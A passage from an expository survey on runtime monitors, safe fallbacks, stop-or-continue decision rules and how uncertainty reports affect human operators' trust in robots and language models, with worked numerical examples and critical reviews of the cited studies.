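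Bansal and colleagues try to reduce unnecessary stops by letting the backup use the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. In an example with an obstacle in the next lane, the older design braked to a halt, while the new one eased off the throttle and completed the route. They prove that the backup may use a learned output only if that output is independent of the detector being checked, since otherwise one fault could disable both. The lane estimates and obstacle detections in their test come from the same model and sensors, so independence may be hard to establish. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles don't move towards or across the car's path, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping off the kerb in front of the car.

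Simplex can use results from the other approaches. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that stress tests should supply known failures and alarm thresholds for the switch, and that verification should supply the safety limits it enforces.

### Large errors that do no harm and small ones that do

Most of the monitors described earlier predict errors in a model's output, but many errors do no harm, while some small ones can cause a crash. If a self-driving car's detector places a pedestrian two metres too far left in one image and two metres too far right in the next, the car may hardly react, whereas a steady error of half a metre could steer it off the road. *EMPERROR* (2024) found that even minor, plausible detection errors could make a learned driving planner behave unsafely.

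*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) demonstrated the difference between a large prediction error and a system failure with a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading from camera images, and a simple controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft stayed on the runway from some positions where the network made large errors, but eventually left it from others where the errors were small. Changing the threshold for a "large" error did not remove this mismatch.

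They therefore trained a monitor on failures of the whole system:

1. For each of 12 combinations of runway, time of day and cloud cover, they calculated which starting positions would lead the aircraft off the runway within eight seconds.
2. They generated 20,000 images per combination and labelled each by whether its position was one of these.
3. They trained a classifier to predict the label from the image alone.

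In new conditions, including two new airports, the monitor caught 90% to 97% of the dangerous images. It learned to flag images where the network confused some runway markings with the centreline, and to treat a position near the edge as potentially dangerous by day but safe at night, when the runway lights were on. Disagreement among five versions of the network was a less reliable warning sign, because all five were sometimes confidently wrong. Most of the monitor's mistakes were near the boundary between safe and dangerous positions, and it also did badly on yellow lines that were absent from its training data.

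The system was much better at detecting failures than at recovering from them. The fallback slowed the aircraft by 0.01 m/s for every image that raised an alarm. In one test case, this reduced the share of starting positions that led to failure from 25.75% to 18.24%, so about 70% of the failures remained. The gentle braking may partly explain this, since at 25 images a second the aircraft would take 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop from 5 m/s. Running the monitor also slowed image processing, which could reach 33 images a second without it.

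### Keeping a safe fallback within reach

Stopping is not always safe. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) gives the example of a drone that should land when its object detector becomes unreliable but might come down on a busy road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this by changing how the robot behaves before anything goes wrong.

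At every step, the robot's controller computes one plan for the task and another that reaches safety without the camera. Both plans must begin with the same action, so if vision fails immediately after that action, the robot can continue with the fallback plan it has already computed. In a simulation, a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. It kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only when it had found a plan that reached the far side. Another drone, which looked for a fallback only after vision failed, had to land on the road.

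Sinha and colleagues also tested the method on a taxiing aircraft whose network had been trained only on clear mornings. They defined a perception failure as an error of more than 1.3 m in position or 7 degrees in heading, and used 100 runs in varied weather to set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction. With the permitted risk set at 10%, none of the 900 test runs left the runway. More than 80% of the stops prevented an aircraft failure. The rest were unnecessary, mainly because the monitor was calibrated to detect perception errors, some of which were harmless. Like other conformal guarantees, this one weakens under distribution shift, and the method has no way to resume normal operation after an alarm.

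Many robots have no obvious safe place to go. FORTRESS, a system described in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), uses large models to find one. A model that interprets images suggests landing places, and a language model lists possible hazards, such as "near human" or "high temperature". These queries take about 4 to 16 seconds each on a small drone's hardware, so FORTRESS runs them in advance. After an alarm, checking a location for hazards takes only a hundredth of a second, and planning a path takes 1.3 seconds on average. That may be fast enough for a hovering drone, but a car at 15 m/s would travel almost 20 m in that time.

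FORTRESS recognises hazards by using a text-embedding model, which represents the meaning of text as numbers, to compare descriptions of a scene with the list. In data from a robot on a construction site, it could distinguish a ladder from a person standing on one. The best of the three embedding models reported had a balanced accuracy of 0.90, slightly above the 0.87 of the best reasoning model that judged each scene directly. The other two scored only 0.73 and 0.66, and the best one had been the weakest of the three on made-up scenes for boats and cars. An engineer would have needed test data from the site to choose between them.

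### When to stop

A fallback has a cost, even when it works. The simplest rule for deciding whether to use it is the one that applied earlier to declining questions: compare that cost with the expected cost of continuing. If p is the chance of failure, C is the cost of a failure and S is the cost of stopping, the system should stop when

pC > S

If a failure causes a loss of 1,000 and stopping causes a loss of 20, the system should stop when the chance of failure is above 20/1,000, or 2%. Continuing has an expected loss of 30 at a 3% chance of failure and 10 at a 1% chance, compared with 20 for stopping. The same rule applies when a language model passes a question to a person, although the loss from stopping then includes that person's time and mistakes.

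The rule assumes that stopping removes the danger. If hard braking leaves a 0.5% chance of an equally bad accident, such as a collision from behind, the threshold for stopping rises to 2.5%. Adding options also changes the threshold. Suppose stopping is safe again, but the car can also slow down, which incurs a loss of 2 and halves the chance of failure. The car should then continue normally when the chance of failure at normal speed is below 0.4%, slow down between 0.4% and 3.6%, and stop above 3.6%.

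Miscalibration leads to a worse decision when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. With the 2% threshold, if the monitor reports 1% when the true chance is 5%, the car continues at an expected loss of 50, when stopping would mean a loss of 20. If it reports 3% when the true chance is 0.5%, the car stops at a loss of 20 to avoid an expected loss of 5. If it reports 30% when the true chance is 60%, the error doesn't affect the decision, because the car should stop either way.

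An average calibration error can therefore be misleading. A monitor with an average error of three percentage points would seem well calibrated, but that error is larger than the 2% threshold itself. Checking calibration near 2% also takes a lot of data. Among 100 cases with a true failure rate of 2%, engineers can expect two failures, and the measured rate has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, it falls to about 0.4.

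Some systems use fixed triggers instead of probabilities. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, describes a monitor that hands an agent's task to a person if the agent repeats an action too often, takes too long or the task is too complex. With the monitor, the agent's success rate rose from 75.8% to 83.6% and its average running time increased twelvefold. This is weak evidence that the monitor helped, because it handed over only three of 517 tasks, too few to explain the improvement. Also, the average run without the monitor lasted about 10 microseconds, far too short for a language model to have done any work.

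### When to think for longer

A system that is unsure can also gather more information before it acts. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated computations as actions. The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the decision, minus the loss from the time and resources it uses.

Suppose the car can run a larger model to check again, with a penalty of 2 for each run. The larger model flags 90% of real failures and 10% of harmless cases. The penalties are still 1,000 for a failure and 20 for a stop.

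| Chance of failure before the check | Best action without it | Expected cost without it | Expected cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Continue | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 3% | Stop | 20 | 7.5 |
| 50% | Stop | 20 | 22 |

When the chance of failure is 3%, the check is useful because its result can change the decision. If the larger model raises no flag, the chance falls to 0.3% and the car can continue. At 50%, the chance would still be 10% without a flag, so the car should stop either way. At 0.01%, the car should continue even after a flag. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify more computation, since the check can't change the decision at 50%, the most uncertain case in the table.

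Chuprov and colleagues build on this work in a general objective for metacognitive systems. Slightly simplified, it is to minimise

average of [loss(x, c) + α × cost(c)] + β × overhead

For each input x, a controller chooses a mode c, such as a small or a large model. The loss measures how badly the system performs the task, cost(c) measures the resources the chosen mode uses, and the overhead measures the resources used by the controller itself or its complexity. The weights α and β set how much these last two terms count relative to the loss.

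Suppose a mistake costs 100, the small model costs 1 per input and the large model costs 20. The controller costs 1 and sends 30% of inputs to the large model.

| Strategy | Mistakes | Cost of mistakes | Cost of models | Controller | Total per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 20% | 20 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Large model only | 5% | 5 | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| Controller with a good cue | 8% | 8 | 6.7 | 1 | 15.7 |
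| Controller that chooses at random | 15.5% | 15.5 | 6.7 | 1 | 23.2 |

The benefit of a controller with a good cue outweighs the computation it uses, but a controller that chooses at random is worse than using the small model for everything. Chuprov and colleagues argue that controllers can often be worth their computation, but leave exactly when to future research. They add that a controller used during training has an advantage, because the computation it uses is spread over the lifetime of the resulting model.

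### Controlling the training process

Rao and Advani's system, in which a language model supervises another model's training, is an example of such a controller. As a fallback in the robot experiments, the supervisor could restore a saved version of the model after performance had fallen for some time. It kept the current settings because the old ones might have caused the same problem again. Training continues while the supervisor works, and the system discards any of the supervisor's responses that arrive too late.

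The language-model supervisor was tested on training runs deliberately set up to go wrong. For a simulated robot arm, it raised the rate of safe success from 0.413 to 0.705 when the settings were too cautious, and from 0.121 to 0.764 when they were too aggressive. Each figure is an average of only three runs. The baseline left the bad settings unchanged, so the results don't show that a language model adjusts them better than a conventional method.

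Chuprov and colleagues' case study concerns federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client, such as a hospital, trains the model on its own records and sends its model updates to a central server, which combines them. The server can't inspect the records, so it has to use the updates to detect faulty or malicious clients. In the paper's terms, the clients do the object-level learning, while the server monitors their updates and controls which ones it accepts.

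The researchers trained a model to classify images of the retina, with 20 clients and 20 rounds of updates. Four of the clients had mislabelled all their images. The researchers compared six methods of combining the updates. Two of them, Trimmed Mean and Bulyan, failed to exclude all the bad clients in some rounds, and the shared model ended up with a higher loss. The method that converged fastest was based on PID control, a common engineering method that responds to the size of an error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. Of the settings they tried for this method, a cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations for excluding a client worked best.

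This is a useful example of monitoring and control working together, but it is weak support for the general argument. The paper ranks the methods but refers readers to a companion paper for their losses and the computation they used, so it does not show that the benefit of monitoring justified the computation. People also chose the method and the cut-off after seeing how each dealt with this particular attack. *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) uses a language model to automate the choice of method. Its largest improvement over simply averaging the updates came when some clients had false labels, though the gains were modest on a simple dataset.

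### Is control of computation worth the trouble?

Chuprov and colleagues consider the objection that there is little point in rationing computing because it keeps getting cheaper. They reply that reasoning about uncertainty should make systems more robust at any scale, and that using fewer resources has economic and environmental benefits. The objection is partly right, because cheaper computing means a smaller α in their formula, and as α approaches zero there is less reason to use a weaker model to save money.

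But even if computing costs less, the car still has only 0.17 seconds on the wet road. In the braking example, the second look could change the decision only when the initial chance of failure was between about 0.2% and 16%, however little computation it used. Robustness is a better argument for metacognition than saving computation, but it depends on the monitor working in unfamiliar conditions, where many of the monitors described earlier did worse.

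Another objection is that a system doesn't need to predict difficulty in advance, because it can generate several answers and use a verifier to pick the best. Chuprov and colleagues reply that this uses even more computation and is often impossible in real time or where safety is critical. This reply seems decisive for the car, which can't try several ways of passing a pedestrian and then choose the one that worked. It could compare them in a simulator first, but only if it had already detected the pedestrian.

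The reply is weaker for tasks that can wait and whose answers are easy to check, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. For such tasks, generating many attempts may well be the better use of computing. Someone still has to decide how many attempts to make and when to give up, which is the kind of problem Russell and Wefald described. A learned verifier can also be wrong, like the monitors described earlier.

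## Telling human operators what the system can and cannot do

Many systems warn a person and leave the response to them. A driver, for example, may ignore the warning or may have been about to stop the car anyway. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, therefore test whether people make better decisions with a warning than without one.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

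*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes over-reliance, or misuse, where people depend on a machine in conditions that violate the assumptions behind it, from under-reliance, or disuse, where they reject a machine that could have done the job. People rarely understand a complex machine completely, so they decide whether to rely on it partly by how much they trust it. Their trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do.

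Trust can be right on average and still lead to bad decisions. In the first section's example, the detector was right 90% of the time overall, 95% by day and 70% at night. A driver who always trusts it 90% relies on it far too much at night and slightly too little by day. A good report should therefore raise trust in some situations and lower it in others. A survey showing that a display increased trust is weak evidence that the display worked.

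### What to report and when

A forecast before a task helps an operator decide whether to give the task to the machine. A confidence report during the task helps them decide whether to take over, and an account of what happened helps them decide afterwards what to repair or retrain.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded work on such reports through its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme, which is now complete. The launch announcement, *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), describes a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One has distinguished people from objects more than 1,000 times, with 90% accuracy, and the other fewer than 100 times, with 99% accuracy.

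The first car's longer record makes its accuracy figure more precise, but doesn't make the car better. If that car was right 900 times in 1,000, its true accuracy is probably between 88% and 92%. If the second car was right 98 times in 99, its true accuracy is probably above 94%. The second car is the better choice unless it built its record on easier roads, which the passenger can't tell from these figures. According to DARPA's *CAML*, a system should also have knowledge of the conditions in which it learned its abilities and the situations where its strategies apply.

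*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) defines a competence statement as a comparison between a system's results and a standard that someone else has set, in a particular context. Its running example is a truck that delivers doughnuts while avoiding a motorcycle gang that wants to steal them. One competence statement is that the truck can avoid the gang over 80 km with 200 kg of doughnuts, at up to 50 km/h, while its roadside sensors are between 0 and 30°C. A dispatcher can check each of these limits against the planned trip.

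The reason for low confidence also matters. Liu and colleagues give three reasons why a medical system might need to answer "I don't know": the evidence conflicts, information about the patient is missing, or the question is outside the system's scope. A doctor could order a test in the second case, but that wouldn't help in the third.

### How to compute machine self-confidence

Hutchins and colleagues introduced the term "machine self-confidence" in 2015 for indicators that warn users about gaps in a system's abilities. Designers had to set the values by hand for each system. Israelsen and colleagues calculate them instead, and divide self-confidence into five factors:

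- Outcome: do the predicted results meet the standard?
- Solver quality: is the plan about as good as one from a trusted planner?
- Model quality: does the system's model of the world match what it observes?
- Alignment: does the system's formal goal match what the user wants?
- Experience: how did earlier attempts at similar tasks go?

They work out the first two in detail. To calculate the outcome factor, the truck simulates the trip many times and compares each result with the minimum acceptable one. G is the average amount by which results exceed the minimum, counting failures as zero, and L is the average shortfall, counting successes as zero. In its simplest form, the score is

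(G − L) / (G + L)

which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the truck must arrive within 30 minutes. In 100 simulated trips, it arrives five minutes early 80 times and ten minutes late 20 times. G is 0.8 × 5 = 4 and L is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the score is 0.33. If the late trips are 30 minutes late, L rises to 6 and the score falls to −0.2. The truck is on time on 80% of trips in both cases, so the score contains information about the size of failures that a success rate leaves out. But it is not a probability, and a dispatcher who reads it as one will misjudge the truck.

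The factors also depend on one another. If the planner has had too little time to find a good route, the outcome score will be low even for an easy trip, and operators can tell why only from the solver score.

A more serious problem is that the simulations come from the system's own model. If the model leaves out the gang, the truck will be confident for the wrong reason. Israelsen and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability. Having people outside the system set the standard gives only limited protection, so they also recommend checking forecasts against real results. DARPA asked CAML's researchers for measures of whether a self-assessment covers every influence on competence, gets each one right and predicts performance accurately. It also asked for a measure of whether the system then maintains the level it stated.

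The method also assumes that the system's perception is accurate. In the car's case, it could assess the choice of route but not the chance that the detector misses someone in the dark. One of the monitors described earlier would have to estimate that chance.

### Experiments with robot operators

Israelsen and colleagues describe a test of these reports with 255 people recruited online to act as supervisors. Each supervisor looked at maps of delivery problems and decided whether to approve or cancel each trip. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if the gang caught the truck and lost a little for cancelling. Supervisors who received both outcome and solver reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than those in the other groups. Their trust in the truck was only slightly higher, which is reasonable because its job was difficult.

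In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) gave 155 people a simulated robot to guide across a grid. Participants could drive the robot themselves, let it drive or abort the mission. The mission failed if the robot drove into a crater. Before some missions, the robot ran 100 simulations and reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". In one group, these reports were random.

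Failures were significantly less common with accurate reports than with none, and people did more of the driving themselves when the robot's confidence was low. But they also aborted more missions, which may explain part of the reduction in failures. People lost five points for a failure and three for an abort, so aborting was better than letting the robot continue only if its chance of failure was above 60%.

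People also tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate, so a bad self-assessment can be worse than none because it can put the wrong party in control. The labels could also mislead. The truck that was sometimes 30 minutes late was on time on 80% of trips, yet this scale would rate it "fair", which the researchers explained as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations.

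### What users think language models know

Language models usually give people an explanation but no confidence score. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. Participants read the answer, usually with an explanation, but did not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. The table compares how well participants' estimates and the model's internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones when the model gave its usual explanations.

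| Model | Questions | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, users' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple-choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple-choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | Short trivia answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' signals contained useful information about errors, but users received little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, users mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made users more confident but no better at spotting mistakes. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a phrase such as "I am not sure".

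Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They showed users answers worded as unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and analysed only the cases where the wording matched the internal score. Users' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but users' own answers did not improve.

It makes sense for users to accept an answer they know is probably wrong if they have no better option. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right on a question with four choices. The other three choices share the remaining 60%, so each has a 20% chance on average, and someone who knows nothing about the subject should still accept the model's answer. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model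 was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

Reports may have improved the results of the doughnut truck's supervisors because the supervisors could cancel. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study that fits this explanation. Confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases the AI was unsure about.

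### Recent trials of uncertainty displays

Having another source of information is not always enough. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, half of them wrong. Participants could search the web or follow links to check the answers. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw one of three displays:

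- A bar with one score for the whole answer reduced people's confidence in their own answers, but they agreed with the model no more or less often.
- A diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning also reduced their confidence, and led them to check other sources less.
- Red shading on uncertain words made people agree with the model more often.

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. People did less checking of their own with the diagram, perhaps because it felt like a check in itself. The researchers suggest that the questions may have been too difficult. The scores may also have been poor, since the researchers deliberately did not select answers for how good their uncertainty estimates were. The trial is therefore better evidence about typical displays than about what a good signal could do.

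People can also do worse with an AI than the AI would do alone. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's prediction, and 48.8% when they also saw an explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was historically right about 76% of the time. At that rate, they would have done much better by copying its predictions.

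Whether people under-rely on an AI can depend on what it concludes. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) paired each statement with an AI's verdict that it was truthful or deceptive, given at one of five levels of confidence. People wrongly rejected confident verdicts that someone was lying. They may have been reluctant to accuse someone based on an AI's verdict, which a more precise confidence score would not change.

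Explaining why an AI is uncertain may add little beyond the certainty score itself. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high. But their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.78 both with and without an explanation of the uncertainty. Their ratings of how much they relied on the AI did not differ significantly either.

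Results on whether hedged wording helps users are mixed. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes research by Kim and colleagues in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a study in which hedging reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. Hedging can help users tell right answers from wrong ones only if the model hedges more on the wrong ones.

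### Alarm fatigue and late handover

People may stop responding to an alarm that is usually false, which is known as alarm fatigue. When failures are rare, about 85% of a good monitor's alarms can be false, as an earlier section calculated. If the monitor catches 90% of failures but the operator ignores half the alarms at random, together they catch only 45% of failures.

An alarm can also be correct but come too late. A driver who is reading a message may need several seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. In five seconds, a car at 15 m/s travels 75 m, so the driver can't be the fallback when a pedestrian is only 25 m ahead. A warning before the car enters the dark stretch of road would be more useful.

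Handing over control can create risks. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), an operator of search-and-rescue robots said that taking manual control had made robots roll over and damaged them. Handing control to the robot can also cause problems. In *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control*, operators lined up a robot with a valve, and the robot closed the valve automatically as soon as the system detected that the robot was in place. The sudden change caused difficulties even though it was planned.

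Handing control to a human operator is easier if the machine can stop and wait. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes a robot that compares its position with the one it predicted and reassesses its chances of success only when the difference is surprising. The robot measures surprise by the total probability of outcomes less likely than the one observed. Suppose it predicts that it will be 2 m along a corridor, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If it is at 1.8 m, less likely positions have a total probability of about 0.046. This is below the researchers' threshold of 0.05, so the robot runs new simulations.

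In ten demonstrations, a box blocked the robot's path. The robot stopped, reassessed and reported "very bad confidence", and the operator drove it around the box. It then reported "very good confidence" and finished the trip on its own. The operator was the paper's first author, so the demonstrations show that the system can work but not that ordinary operators would respond as well. The best threshold for reassessing depends on the job. Conlon and colleagues suggest a sensitive one for a Mars rover and a less sensitive one for a robot delivering food in San Francisco, where frequent reassessments would cause delays.

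### The user's own metacognition

Deciding whether to rely on a machine also requires people to judge themselves. Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* that generative AI demands a lot of metacognition from users. People have to know what they want and how to break the task into parts to write a good prompt, and they need a realistic idea of their own ability to judge the answer when they evaluate it. Tankelevitch and colleagues propose that AI tools should support these skills, for instance by helping users plan, and should reduce the demands on users by being easier to understand and customise.

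Some experiments suggest that AI can make people worse at judging their own performance. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 participants. Among those who saw a model's answers and stated confidence, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, but their own confidence rose from 69% to 85%, so their overconfidence grew from about 6 percentage points to about 15.

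Designers also cannot assume that users who think they know a subject will catch the errors. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, people who rated their own expertise highly were not significantly better than others at judging GPT-3.5's answers (AUROC 0.600 against 0.579). A small study of nurse scheduling, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), found no significant relationship between people's confidence in their decisions and how well they did. More confident participants accepted fewer of the AI's suggestions, so misplaced self-confidence could lead people to rely on the AI too little. Showing uncertainty made participants less confident, which would be an improvement only if they had been overconfident.

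### A model of the partner or a single number

Nirenburg and colleagues, who contributed to Shakarian and Wei's book, argue that trust in human-machine teams requires metacognition, with explicit models of oneself and one's partner. The alternative view is that a numerical signal is enough if someone receives it when they have to make a decision.

Aviation provides some support for explicit models. Israelsen and colleagues note that an automated aircraft can respond to a command in a way that airline pilots don't expect. A confidence score would not prevent this, because pilots need to predict what the automation will do as well as whether it will succeed.

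In Karen Feigh's research, summarised in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), giving people a better understanding of the information behind an automated suggestion improved their performance. They trusted the AI less and were better at recognising its mistakes. This is evidence that people need a model of the machine. A display of the machine's inputs could be enough to give them one, so the finding does not show that the machine needs an explicit model of itself.

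The robot experiments support the simpler view, because a short report helped operators who knew little about how the robot planned its route. In several other trials, explanations gave no measurable benefit beyond that of a prediction or a confidence score. But these were brief tasks in which people mostly had to accept or reject the system's output, or take control. Explicit models would probably matter more in teams whose members work together for months and have to anticipate each other's actions, which the trials did not test.

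Even for a single handover, the system needs an estimate of the operator's ability as well as its own confidence. Suppose a robot has a 60% chance of getting past an obstacle. Handing over control makes sense if the operator has an 80% chance, but not if the operator has a 40% chance and might roll the robot over. A record of how often the operator has succeeded at similar obstacles might be enough for this estimate.
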